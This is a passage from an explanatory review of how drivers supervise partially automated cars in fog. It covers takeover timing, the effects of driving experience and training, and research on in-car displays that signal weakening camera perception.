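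Danger often increased after the takeover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. The drivers had stepped in because a gap was closing, and braking takes time to reverse that, so these figures don't mean that taking over made matters worse. But an experiment that stops measuring when the driver first touches the pedal doesn't capture this continued fall in time to collision.

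Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 323, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was plainly visible in the video but was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared in it late or was inconsistent with it. These 97 cases look much like silent failures on real roads, although Wang and Zhou do not attribute them to a particular sensor or piece of software. The driver intervened in all 97, but the collection contains only takeovers, so it leaves out any driver who trusted the car and never took control.

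### A time budget at 100 km/h

The time budget starts at the first usable sign of trouble. If the driver can only brake, it ends when the distance to the obstacle equals the stopping distance. From 100 km/h, as noted earlier, that is 77 metres on a wet road or 44 metres on a dry track.

The table applies these distances to a stationary obstacle in fog with 100 metres of visibility, using the same illustrative contrast thresholds as before (20% for the detector and 5% for a person). In the last row, the driver sees a fog bank from 300 metres away and the obstacle stands at the bank's near edge, which is the worst place for it.

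| First usable sign | Distance to obstacle | Time to impact | Time budget, wet road | Time budget, dry track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover request when the camera detects a dark car | 54 m | 1.9 s | None | 0.4 s |
| Driver sees a pale grey lorry | 60 m | 2.2 s | None | 0.6 s |
| Driver sees a dark car | 100 m | 3.6 s | 0.8 s | 2.0 s |
| Driver sees the fog bank | 300 m | 10.8 s | 8.0 s | 9.2 s |

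A takeover request that the car issues only when it detects the obstacle comes too late here. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would touch the brake about 0.8 seconds after the crash. A warning can help only if the fog itself triggers it, before the camera detects an obstacle.

A driver who is watching the road does better than the camera, but not by enough to avoid a crash. Suppose the driver sees a dark car at 100 metres and also takes 2.72 seconds to brake. On a wet road, the driver's car would still hit it at about 83 km/h. The 2.72-second average comes from people responding to requests to take over, so an attentive driver with a foot near the pedal could well be faster. However, that driver also has to decide that the car won't brake by itself.

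A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake may be unable to stop in time, because both must start braking by the same point to stop before the obstacle. The driver may still be able to steer around it, but would need to know that the next lane was empty while seeing only 100 metres of it.

A moving lorry leaves more time than a stationary car because the gap closes more slowly. Lower speed helps in every case. A driver who saw a dark obstacle at 100 metres and took 2.72 seconds to respond could stop in time on a wet road only at about 75 km/h or less. A driver who needed 5 seconds would have to stay below about 55 km/h. For the pale lorry, even the average driver would have to stay below about 52 km/h.

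The fog bank is the only sign in the table that leaves time for an ordinary takeover. Slowing gently from 100 to 55 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 6 seconds and 134 metres. If the fog is visible from 300 metres away, the driver has another 6 seconds before braking to notice it, realise it may affect the cameras and decide to slow down. At night, the fog bank is often invisible until the car is inside it, so the driver may have none of that time.

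## Which kinds of experience help, and which mislead?

Drivers approaching a fog bank have time to slow down only if they recognise it as a problem for the cameras. Whether experience helps them do this may depend on what kind it is. Experience can mean years of driving, hours with the automation switched on, encounters with situations the automation cannot handle, or knowledge of why it fails in them. A driver can have a lot of one kind and none of another. Someone who has driven for thirty years may be new to Level 2 automation, and someone who has commuted with it for two years may never have used it in fog.

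Most of the research concerns ordinary traffic, or adaptive cruise control in clear weather, so its results apply to failing cameras only by analogy.

### Years of driving

Driving experience appears to help people supervise a Level 2 car in ordinary traffic. *Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles* (He, DeGuzman and Donmez, 2021) compared 16 experienced drivers with 16 novices in a simulator. The experienced drivers had held a full licence for more than eight years and driven over 20,000 km in the past year. The novices had held theirs for less than three years and driven less than 10,000 km. Of the 32 participants, 26 had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, so the groups differed mainly in ordinary driving experience. They also differed in age, with the experienced drivers averaging about 38 and the novices about 21.

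Each participant took four drives of about five minutes. Near the end of each drive, there was a traffic event that an alert driver could foresee. In one, a slow tractor on a bend made a line of cars brake one after another. The clues were the tractor, the shrinking gaps and the brake lights further up the line, and the event began when the car directly ahead braked. In another, a car was catching up with a slow lorry in the right-hand lane and was likely to pull out in front of the participant. He and colleagues counted drivers as anticipating an event if they looked at a clue and then acted before the event began, or got ready to act, for example by moving a foot to the brake or holding a finger over the button that switched off the automation.

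Drivers anticipated the event in 38 of the 128 drives. The odds of anticipating it were 2.92 times as high for experienced drivers as for novices. For example, if novices anticipated one event in five, experienced drivers would anticipate about two in five. The estimate is rough because so few people took part (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 7.32).

Experienced drivers did not look at the clues significantly more than novices did, so He and colleagues suggest that the experienced drivers interpreted the clues better. Caution may also have helped, because the experienced drivers scored one point lower than novices on a five-point scale of complacency about everyday automated devices.

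Experienced drivers' advantage came partly from preparing to act. When He and colleagues counted only control actions, such as braking, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The researchers think experienced drivers may have waited to see whether the situation would develop as expected, much as Hopkins's drivers did at the junction. In fog, waiting like this could use up all the time available to respond.

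A distraction could cancel the benefit of experience. Half of the experienced drivers and half of the novices could work on a phrase-matching task on a screen beside the dashboard. On average, they first looked at a clue 2.7 seconds later than drivers without the task, and their odds of anticipating an event were about a third as high (0.34 times). Experience multiplied the odds by 2.92. If the two effects simply combine, an experienced driver with the task would anticipate events about as well as a novice without it (2.92 × 0.34 ≈ 1).

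These were all traffic events that the automation could handle without help, and nobody had to foresee a sensor failure. Twenty years of driving teach a person how lorries, tractors and impatient drivers behave, but not when a camera will lose a pale lorry in mist. This experience may still help indirectly, because a driver who sees brake lights coming on at the edge of a fog bank and slows down is safer whatever the camera detects.

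### Hours with the automation

With use, people's confidence about a system grows faster than their knowledge of it. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022), Carney, Gaspar and colleagues followed people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Over six months, 37 owners took the same true-or-false test of the system's functions and limits six times and rated their confidence in each answer.

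The owners' average score rose from 69% to 75%, which could be chance (p = 0.08), but their average confidence rose from 71% to 84%, which is very unlikely to be. At the first test, they already answered about 90% of the questions about the system's functions correctly, so most of what they had left to learn was about its limits. Their score on limits rose from 58% to 66%, with nearly all of that gain in the first eight weeks.

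By the end of the six-month study, 12 of the 37 owners combined weak knowledge with high confidence, averaging 67% on the test and 90% in confidence. Their confidence had risen by 18.5 percentage points during the study, while their score had fallen by 3.6. The fall may be partly an artefact, because Carney and colleagues grouped owners by their final results, which puts people who happened to do badly on the last test into the weak groups.

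A survey of 287 users of driver assistance in China found a similar mismatch (Huang, He and colleagues, *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, 2023). Respondents rated their familiarity with these systems at 8.2 out of 10 on average, yet only 9% had a relatively strong mental model of cruise control and lane centring. About half of the respondents owned a Tesla and 91% were men, so the sample does not represent drivers in general.

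Learning also slows early. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 people who were new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. According to Carney and colleagues' summary, they learned fastest in the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, or about 185 km. A commuter could cover that distance in a week, probably without driving in fog.

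Attention can decline as drivers gain experience with automation. Reagan and colleagues ran four-week field trials of partial automation on motorway-type roads, published in 2021 and 2025. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the odds of drivers being distracted or having their hands off the wheel while the automation was on increased over the weeks. The cars had systems from 2017, and newer ones monitor drivers differently, often by tracking their eyes. The trials are still valuable because they took place on real roads, where looking away was risky.

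### Having met its limits

Nkusi and colleagues tested whether experiencing a system's limits keeps drivers more alert than problem-free use. In a simulator at the Technical University of Munich, 45 people made the same 25-minute city commute five times over 9 to 13 days. The Level 2 system let them take their hands off the wheel but warned them if they looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for 10 seconds in total within half a minute.

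For 22 of the drivers, the automation handled everything until near the end of the last drive. The other 23 reached five system limits in every drive. Some were at fixed places, such as left turns at large junctions, while others depended on conditions, including heavy rain. Each time, the car issued a takeover request with a sound and a message, then switched the automation off four seconds later.

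About 19 minutes into the last drive, both groups met a silent failure. A construction barricade blocked the lane, with a 10 km/h speed-limit sign 50 metres before it. The automation responded to neither, and the display still showed it as on. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barricade.

| Result | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
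| Average trust score over the five drives | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Share of time looking away from the road | About 20% | About 20% |
| Time looking at the instrument cluster | Less | More |
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barricade | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced the system's limits reacted significantly sooner. In a random pairing of one driver from each group, the driver with that experience would have about a two-in-three chance of reacting first. The collisions are weaker evidence, because one more or one fewer would completely change the result. Even so, two of 22 drivers hit a clearly visible barricade at city speed while an eye-tracking system monitored their attention.

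In the group without limits, individual glances away from the road tended to get longer over the first four drives. They changed less in the other group. Nkusi and colleagues describe this pattern but did not test it statistically.

The lower trust score is weak evidence that experiencing the system's limits reduces trust, because the group that experienced them already trusted the system significantly less before its first drive. Nkusi and colleagues ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart instead of assigning people at random, so that group may have been more cautious to begin with. This could also explain part of its faster reactions.

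Other research suggests that people understand a system better after encountering its limits. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) examined how people's understanding of cruise control changed with the number and type of "edge cases" (situations beyond the system's capability) they encountered. ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* reports that people who encountered both rare edge cases and routine events understood the system better than those who encountered only routine events.

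#### Do announced limits teach people to wait for a warning?

In a study by Nkusi and colleagues, drivers who had received about 25 takeover requests reacted faster than the other drivers when no request came. The researchers had recognised that drivers who received a request at every difficult junction might come to expect one every time, and they did not predict which group would be faster. The result is evidence against a general habit of waiting for warnings.

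The experiment is weaker evidence about bad weather. The barricade was in plain view and did not resemble the situations in which the car had issued requests. Drivers who encountered heavy rain as a system limit always received a request, and the experiment did not later test them in heavy rain without one. A driver who has received a request in each of the last five downpours might still wait for one in the sixth, even after learning to watch for barricades.

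The extra glances at the instrument cluster are also ambiguous. Nkusi and colleagues interpret them as better monitoring, which is reasonable because the cluster shows whether the automation is on. But takeover requests appear there too, so some drivers may have been checking for one, and the cluster would look normal in a silent failure.

Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed at least one Tesla user who already relied on warnings to decide when to stop using the system in heavy rain. This habit would be hard to unlearn because it usually works. The hypothetical detector that catches 85% of dangerously degraded minutes would give a driver almost six correct alerts for every such minute it missed, and the driver would probably notice only the alerts.

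A better test would give drivers several takeover requests in heavy rain, then have the system miss an obstacle in equally heavy rain without warning them. If those drivers braked later than drivers who had received no requests, the worry would be justified for weather.

#### How long the lesson lasts

The caution that follows a failure can fade within minutes. For *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek put 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway and let them watch videos. The drivers rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 eight times during each 15-minute drive. In the last drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the rest.

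Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of timing. The published averages and their spread are consistent with late failures reducing trust by anything from about 12 percentage points less than early ones to 19 points more.

Drivers whose failures came early were already regaining trust ten seconds after the second swerve ended. They had watched the road more after the first swerve, but by the end of the drive they watched it no more than at the start. Ebinger and colleagues had told them nothing about the system's limits, so they couldn't predict when it might swerve again. Several minutes of smooth driving may therefore have seemed good evidence that the problem was over.

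Drivers can also learn from a failure without losing trust in the system. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues found that drivers understood cruise control more accurately after it had failed but trusted it as much as before. Of the two, only their understanding influenced how they reacted to the failure.

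Ebinger and colleagues also included a drive in heavy rain with low visibility. Compared with an earlier sunny drive, average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8, and the average number of times drivers took over rose from 1.3 to 3.3. The share of time they spent looking at the videos fell from 42% to 27%. The experiment cannot show whether rain alone made drivers more careful, because the car also swerved slightly four times during the rainy drive, and the drivers believed that half their payment depended on how well they drove. A car that has merely stopped detecting obstacles in rain would not swerve, so its drivers would not have that sign of a problem.

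### Knowing why it fails

Drivers tend to forget system limits they have read about but never encountered. Sullivan and Flannagan, in *Understanding Lane-Keeping Assist*, draw this conclusion from earlier research on adaptive cruise control, including a 2013 study by Beggiato and Krems. In the ten-drive study by Beggiato and colleagues, drivers also seemed less aware of limits they had not observed. This is a particular problem for fog, because a driver who reads about it when buying the car in April may not encounter it until November, and may have forgotten the information by then.

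People who do remember the limits respond somewhat better. In *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (2020), Gaspar, Carney and colleagues gave 231 people a four-question quiz about adaptive cruise control and recruited high and low scorers. They then widened the gap by showing the high scorers diagrams and detailed explanations of what the system could and could not do, while teaching the low scorers only how to operate it. In a test straight afterwards, the high scorers got 92% of the questions about limits right and the low scorers 47%.

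Both groups of 39 people then drove for about 40 minutes on a simulated daytime highway. Cruise control failed silently three times. Once, the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a slow motorcycle, and the participant's car sped up towards it. The system also failed to respond to a work zone and to a vehicle that had drifted towards the edge of the lane.

Among drivers who switched cruise control off, the well-informed group did so sooner, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They also stayed further from the obstacle (p = 0.04), and more of them switched the system off when the motorcycle appeared. They had three collisions to the other group's five, too few to compare.

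Knowledge had a modest effect, accounting for roughly 10 to 13% of the variation in response time (correlations between test scores and response times ranged from −0.31 to −0.36). Part of that effect may come from practice, because 18 people in the well-informed group had driven a car with adaptive cruise control, compared with three in the other group. When 27 of Carney's owners took the same simulated drive, their test scores did not predict how quickly they responded.

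Knowing why a system has a limit should help a driver more than knowing a list of limits, because the driver can apply the reason to new situations. The well-informed group in Gaspar and colleagues' study learned that the radar detects only what is directly in front of it, which explains why cruise control might miss a motorcycle near the edge of the lane and respond late to a merging car.

The equivalent fact for cameras is that a detector needs contrast. Drivers who know this can work out that mist, condensation and low sun cause similar problems, and that a pale lorry will disappear before a black car, whereas the warning "heavy rain may affect the system" alone gives them no reason to worry about thin mist. None of these experiments tested whether people make such inferences while driving, so the advantage is plausible but unproven.

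### Can instruction replace experience?

#### Owner's manuals

Sullivan and Flannagan gave 32 people excerpts from the owner's manual of one of two cars and let them read for as long as they wanted. The participants then drove that car on a real highway for about an hour and a half, once a week for five weeks. Both manuals clearly stated that adaptive cruise control might not detect small vehicles. Even so, participants' agreement with the statement that it detects vehicles of all sizes averaged 4.5 out of 5 and did not change over the five drives.

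The manuals and the drives left people undecided about using the systems in bad weather. On a scale from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate), they rated using cruise control in snow or rain at 3.0, which is neutral. Men rated lane keeping in those conditions at 2.8 on average, and women rated it at 2.2. None of these ratings changed significantly from drive to drive, but the rating for lane keeping in construction zones fell by about 0.15 points per drive, perhaps because drivers saw it perform poorly there.

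One car steered continuously to stay in the middle of the lane, while the other corrected its path only near the lane markings. Drivers rated the first car's cruise control one point higher for use on curves, although the two cruise controls were similar. Sullivan and Flannagan suggest that the constant, noticeable steering raised confidence in the whole system. In fog, steady lane keeping could likewise raise a driver's confidence that the car will detect a lorry.

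#### Demonstrations

A dealer can demonstrate how to switch a system on and how it follows the car in front, but the new owners in Carney's study already understood most of its functions. They knew much less about its limits, which are harder to show on a short drive in good weather. A demonstration in which everything works may even add to the problem. In the dissertation *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation* (2015), Beggiato found that a description that omitted potential problems raised trust only temporarily, and that unexpected limits then steadily lowered it.

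Beggiato also found that experience gradually corrected wrong ideas about a system, but judged trial and error insufficient without accompanying information. A driver who relies on trial and error might learn how fog affects the system by crashing.

#### Simulator practice

Participants in the studies by Gaspar's and Carney's teams took the same simulated drive, so the effects of a single training session and six months of ownership can be roughly compared. The trained group scored higher on the knowledge test than the owners and responded significantly faster to the motorcycle. The two groups were about equally fast when the vehicle ahead drifted out of the middle of the lane, and did not differ significantly at the work zone.

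This comparison makes training look more efficient than it is, because Gaspar and colleagues selected people who already did well on their quiz and tested them on the day of the training. Nobody checked what the trained drivers remembered six months later.

Instructions can fail even when people remember them. The drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment had received clear instructions, but half an hour of faultless automated driving may have shaped their expectations more than the instructions did.

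Practice in a simulator could address this by letting people experience a silent failure safely. He and colleagues used a simple version of this to prepare participants for their experiment. They described the system's limits, had participants repeat them correctly, then ran a practice drive in which cruise control failed to cope with hard braking. They did not test the effect of this preparation.

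A training programme for fog could first explain contrast, then let drivers approach dark cars and pale lorries in several densities of fog. The system should give a warning on only some drives, so that drivers do not learn to rely on warnings. Because drivers forget limits that were only described to them, a short repeat each autumn would probably help more than a longer course on the day they buy the car. No experiment described here tested such a programme, and private drivers are not required to take one.

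### A hundred uneventful wet drives

Suppose a commuter makes 100 drives in wet weather with a Level 2 system and sees no failure. It would be natural to conclude that the system copes well with rain. Even if every drive were a fair test, the evidence would be weaker than it seems. If the system visibly failed on 1 wet drive in 100, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 drives would be:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

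More than a third of such commuters would therefore experience no failures. Even 100 drives without a failure establish, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

Most wet drives are not a fair test, because a camera that misses distant obstacles causes no trouble on a clear road. Suppose that the cameras are dangerously degraded on 20 of the 100 drives, and that on any one of those 20 there is a 1 in 50 chance of an obstacle that the camera needs to detect from far away. The chance that all 100 drives pass without incident is then:

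0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

Two thirds of commuters would see nothing wrong, although their cameras were dangerously degraded on every fifth drive.

The lesson that a commuter should draw is therefore very small. Imagine one who starts out thinking it equally likely that the cameras degrade this often or that they never do. By Bayes' rule, 100 uneventful drives should lower the probability of frequent degradation from 50% to:

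0.67 / (0.67 + 1) ≈ 40%

Over 100 drives, a commuter who treats every quiet drive as proof that the cameras worked would become almost certain that they never degrade. Another commuter with the same 100 drives would be less certain if they realised that a camera can fail without anything happening.

Careful driving hides failures too. Someone who brakes early whenever a lorry appears in the spray never finds out whether the car would have braked by itself. Braking early is the safe choice, but the most attentive supervisors may therefore see the fewest failures and could come to think their caution unnecessary.

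Most of the drives may also have been in drizzle, which reduces the contrast of a distant object far less than fog does. A hundred such drives are reasonable evidence about drizzle, but a commuter may remember them as evidence about "bad weather" and expect the system to work in much worse conditions than it can. The first foggy morning then seems no different from the earlier drives.

Even an uneventful drive can provide useful evidence if the driver checks how far away oncoming cars first appear on the display. Oncoming cars suit this check because drivers meet them on most wet drives, whereas obstacles in the lane are rare.

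## Can displays show a driver that perception is weakening?

A driver can use an ordinary display as a rough test of the cameras by checking how far away oncoming cars appear on the screen. Researchers have also tried three main designs of display built for this purpose in driving simulators. A confidence gauge rates how well the system can currently cope, a detection view marks the objects the software has found, and a plan view draws the path the car is about to follow.

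All three depend on software that may itself be failing, and each leaves the driver with something to work out.

| Design | What the driver must infer | If the software misses a lorry in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence gauge | Which objects the car may miss, and at what distance | The reading drops only if the software has detected the fog |
| Detection view | That an object visible through the windscreen has no mark | The lorry has no mark, but the driver must see the lorry to know this |
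| Plan view | That the path runs into something | The path continues straight ahead, as on an empty road |

### Confidence gauges

With an alert, the manufacturer decides how bad conditions must be before the car warns the driver. A gauge leaves more of that decision to the driver, who might ignore a middling reading in sunshine but slow down at the same reading in mist. However, the driver can't work out from a reading of 70% whether to slow to 90 km/h or 50 km/h.

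Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested an early display of this kind. Their simulated cruise control used radar, which heavy rain could block. A small dashboard screen showed a yellow shape that moved and grew as the car approached the vehicle ahead. Dashed lines marked the point where cruise control could no longer brake hard enough. As rain weakened the radar, the shape faded from yellow to grey. When the radar lost the vehicle, the shape froze, then jumped to its correct position once the signal returned.

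Twenty-four people drove in heavy traffic and in rain, some with the display and some without. In traffic, the vehicle ahead often braked harder than cruise control could. Drivers with the display responded faster and had no collisions, while those without it had five. In rain, the display made no significant difference to how drivers responded when the radar failed.

One reason is that many drivers had already reacted to the rain. In the largest group of early switch-offs, 29 happened in rain, at about a quarter of its maximum intensity on average. Of these, 13 were by drivers without the display and 16 by drivers with it. Because people used cruise control so little in the rain, they braked in response to only 46 radar failures, too few to detect a modest benefit from the display.

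The display's design was also at fault. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading colour was an ineffective cue and made it harder to notice that the shape had stopped moving. A frozen shape also looks like a steady gap, but a car that no longer detected the vehicle ahead sped up towards 55 mph (89 km/h), so the gap could be shrinking.

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) gave drivers a more direct gauge of how well an automated car could cope with snow. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes it as seven bars in the instrument cluster. Drivers with the bars could look away from the road and do other things for longer than drivers without them, yet they took over faster. That is a good result if the gauge is accurate, because drivers can save their attention for when it is needed. But if the bars stayed high while snow hid an obstacle, drivers with the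 bars would be more likely than those without them to be looking away.

Kunze and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to the problem of fog. They put 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car that drove at 70 mph (113 km/h) for 20 minutes while visibility varied between about 1,000 and 91 metres. The drivers searched for targets on a tablet. One group had a gauge in the instrument cluster that showed a picture of a heartbeat and a number, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen turned red for half a second whenever the rate went up. The comparison group had no gauge.

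Without the heartbeat, drivers' trust in the car and the rate at which they solved the search task did not vary with visibility, even though they could have seen the fog by looking up. With the heartbeat, drivers trusted the car less and did less of the task as the fog thickened. The share of time they spent looking at the road was about 22 percentage points higher in the 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the fog was thickest, than in the 40 seconds before that.

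The takeover request came 7 seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle. Drivers with the heartbeat made their first input after 2.09 seconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for drivers without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But they handled the rest of the takeover better: their minimum time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds instead of 1.64, and they swerved less sharply. This fits the earlier evidence that fog impairs takeovers mostly after the driver's first reaction.

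Drivers with the gauge spent 12% of their time looking at it before the request, reported more effort, and particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Even in the clearest conditions, they solved fewer search tasks than the comparison group. A Level 2 driver who glances at a gauge may spend less time watching the road. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can notice with their peripheral vision, and cite research in which people who monitored a visual gauge for a long time missed changes in it.

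The heartbeat was also more accurate than any real gauge could be, because the simulator set it directly from the visibility. As in Li's experiment, the car issued a request for an obstacle that a camera could not have detected, because it was about 219 metres ahead and visibility in the fog was 91 metres. The experiment is good evidence that an accurate gauge prepares people for a limit the car announces, but it did not test what they would do if the gauge rose and no request followed.

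### Boxes around detected objects

A detection view gives drivers information about particular objects. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 48 drivers each met six silent failures. For some drivers, a simulated head-up display drew boxes on the road scene: blue around pedestrians, red around vehicles and obstacles, and yellow around traffic lights and signs. These drivers could compare an object with its box without looking down at a screen. Other drivers saw a green line showing the car's path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, both the boxes and the line, or no overlay.

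When the system failed, no alarm sounded, and the overlays changed as they might in a real failure. The display left out the box around the hazard, drew the green line through the hazard, or did both.

Drivers rated their own awareness 0.61 points higher with boxes alone than with no overlay, and 0.45 points higher than with boxes and the line together. The average rating was 5.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combination put too much on the windscreen. The line had more effect on trust, raising it by 15.5 points on its own and by 20.8 points with boxes, where the average was 46.

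Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events analysed. The type of overlay had no significant direct effect on success. In a further analysis, drivers with any of the three overlays reported greater awareness, and those who reported greater awareness were more likely to succeed. The overlays may therefore have helped indirectly. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew the outcome. A driver who had just failed to take over successfully might well give a low rating for that reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which makes the indirect benefit less certain than it appears from the statistics.

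The experiment did not vary the weather, though half the drivers drove at night. After allowing for other factors, the odds of a successful takeover at night were about a fifteenth of those in daylight. Drivers also rated their awareness slightly lower at night, although the paper's discussion reports the opposite. With only six people for each combination of overlay and lighting, the experiment was too small to show whether boxes still help when the hazard is hard to see.

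In fog, a driver can't notice that a lorry has no box around it if they can't see the lorry. At 100 km/h on a wet road with 100 metres of visibility, the driver first sees a dark stationary car only 0.8 seconds before the last moment to brake, as calculated earlier, so a missing box can help for at most that long.

In thinner fog, with 200 metres of visibility, the same interval is 4.4 seconds for the dark car and about 1.5 seconds for a pale grey lorry. Boxes are therefore likely to help most in thin mist. The driver also needs to know how far away boxes usually appear. Otherwise, a car without a box at 150 metres could mean either that perception is weakening or that 150 metres is beyond the software's usual range.

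A detection view can also show the opposite error, a box drawn around a reflection. In clear weather the driver can see that nothing is there, but in fog the box might mark a real vehicle that the driver cannot see yet, so the only safe response is to slow down.

### A line showing the plan

A plan view is only informative if the driver compares the line with the road. If the line bends around a parked van, the software has probably detected the van. If it runs through the van, or shows no sign of stopping behind it, the driver should take over. This is easier than judging from the car's movements, because the line shows a swerve or a stop a few seconds before it happens.

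The plan view is also the most convincing display when the software is wrong. If the software misses a lorry, the display still draws the path as neatly as any other. At 100 km/h, a path covering the next 5 seconds extends 139 metres ahead. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the driver could not see a lorry standing 120 metres away, and if the software had missed it too, the display would show an unbroken green path past that point.

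Drivers trusted the car more when they had the line, even though the car had run into hazards during the drive they were rating. A manufacturer that judged displays by customers' trust might therefore choose the line, or the combination, over the boxes, which improved awareness more.

### When a display encourages drivers to wait

An accurate display can also make drivers less active. For *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, He, Kanaan and Donmez studied 24 experienced and 24 novice drivers at the University of Toronto. As in He's comparison of experienced drivers with novices, they drove a simulated Level 2 car through foreseeable traffic events and could work on a phrase-matching task. Some events required the driver to step in, while the automation could handle the others.

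Sixteen drivers had a basic display that showed only whether the automation was on. Another 16 also had up to four green bars on the road ahead. More bars meant the vehicle in front could brake harder without exceeding what cruise control could handle. If the car could not stop in time, the bars turned red, a brake symbol appeared and a takeover request sounded. The last 16 had the bars and takeover requests, plus a small map in the corner of the windscreen that showed the vehicles involved in a possible conflict and where they might go.

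The bars and requests made drivers less likely to look ahead. Across 128 events, no driver with this display intervened before the event began. Their odds of anticipating an event, by acting or getting ready to act, were about a quarter of those with the basic display. Adding the map raised the odds to 2.6 times those with the basic display. Drivers who had the bars and requests without the map also took longest to look at the clues in the traffic, and spent the most time on the phrase-matching task once those clues appeared.

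Over-reliance is the likely explanation. The requests were always right and came every time the driver was needed, so a driver lost little by waiting for one. Some drivers moved a hand or foot into position, which suggests they had recognised the danger, but still waited for the request before acting. Drivers with the bars and requests rated their trust in the automation 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than drivers with the basic display. Their reported workload did not differ, so there is no sign that they waited because the display overwhelmed them.

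The requests did make the necessary takeovers safer. When drivers had to act, those with the bars and requests kept a longer minimum gap than those with the basic display, and those with the map kept the longest. In a silent failure, however, drivers would still have the habit of waiting, but no request would come to make up for it. The Munich commuters who reacted sooner to a barricade after many takeover requests may have differed partly because they had no capability bars to reassure them between requests.

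Another weakness of the bars is that they show only how hard a detected vehicle can brake before cruise control runs out of braking power. If the cameras fail in fog and the software loses that vehicle, a display like this has no gap to measure and may look the same as it would on an open road.

The map's benefit is also harder to reproduce in a real car. The simulator supplied every vehicle's position, and the display picked out only the vehicles that mattered, which gave drivers part of the answer. He and colleagues point out that a real version would rely heavily on messages from other vehicles and the road. A map drawn from the car's own cameras would leave out the same lorry the automation had missed.

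### Warnings before the takeover

Adding sound and touch to a display can reduce the checking that Kunze's participants disliked. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, compared a basic display with a fuller one in a simulator study of 40 drivers aged 39 to 65, run over three weekly sessions. In the fuller version, a yellow cloud grew and turned red as the system approached a limit, and a short message gave the reason. When the automation switched off, tones sounded and the steering wheel jerked.

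After the automation switched off in dense fog, one of the limits, drivers with the fuller display stayed an average of about 0.30 metres from the lane centre, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. (The paper's running text swaps the two groups' figures.) Drivers with the fuller display had not looked at the instrument cluster significantly more than the others beforehand, so they may have noticed the cloud in their peripheral vision or responded to the tones and the wheel. Since the fuller display added all of these at once, the experiment cannot show which one helped.

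Both groups knew more about fog's effects on the system by the end, but drivers with the fuller display did not learn significantly more. The researchers think the fog message may have been too brief, because it appeared only about 3 seconds before the automation switched off, compared with 20 seconds for sharp bends. Drivers also reported a higher workload with the fuller display, and their trust grew more over the three weeks. Their better lane position is useful, but it doesn't show that they would have braked sooner for an obstacle the car had missed.

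An advisory warning comes earlier still and asks the driver to pay attention, but not to take over. In *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (2022), Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues issued such warnings about 40 seconds before a takeover request in a simulated Level 3 car. They matched each warning to what the driver was doing. Drivers playing a game on a phone received a text message, those watching a film felt the seat vibrate, those reading heard a voice, and those talking to a passenger saw a message on the windscreen.

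The 19 drivers in the analysis reacted faster and steered more steadily when warnings were matched to their activity than when every warning was spoken. Nobody drove without advisory warnings, so the experiment shows the value of this matching but not of warning people early. Drivers also wanted to know the reason for a warning. One who felt the seat vibrate did not know what had caused it or what to do. The hazards were fallen trees, roadworks, police roadblocks and broken-down cars, so a driver who looked up after a warning had a chance of seeing the problem. But in thin mist, a driver who looked up after "Please pay attention" might see a fairly clear road and go back to watching a film.

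### What a weather display would need to show

A distance is probably the most useful figure for a driver in fog. When visibility is 100 metres, a display might show that the cameras can detect a dark car from 54 metres, but that the driver's own car needs 105 metres to stop on a wet road from its current speed of 100 km/h, including the second before the brakes take hold. It could then recommend a maximum speed of about 67 km/h. Monsaingeon and colleagues' display gave this kind of advice for sharp bends, telling drivers to slow to 85 km/h, but its first message for fog only warned that visibility was limited and advised care.

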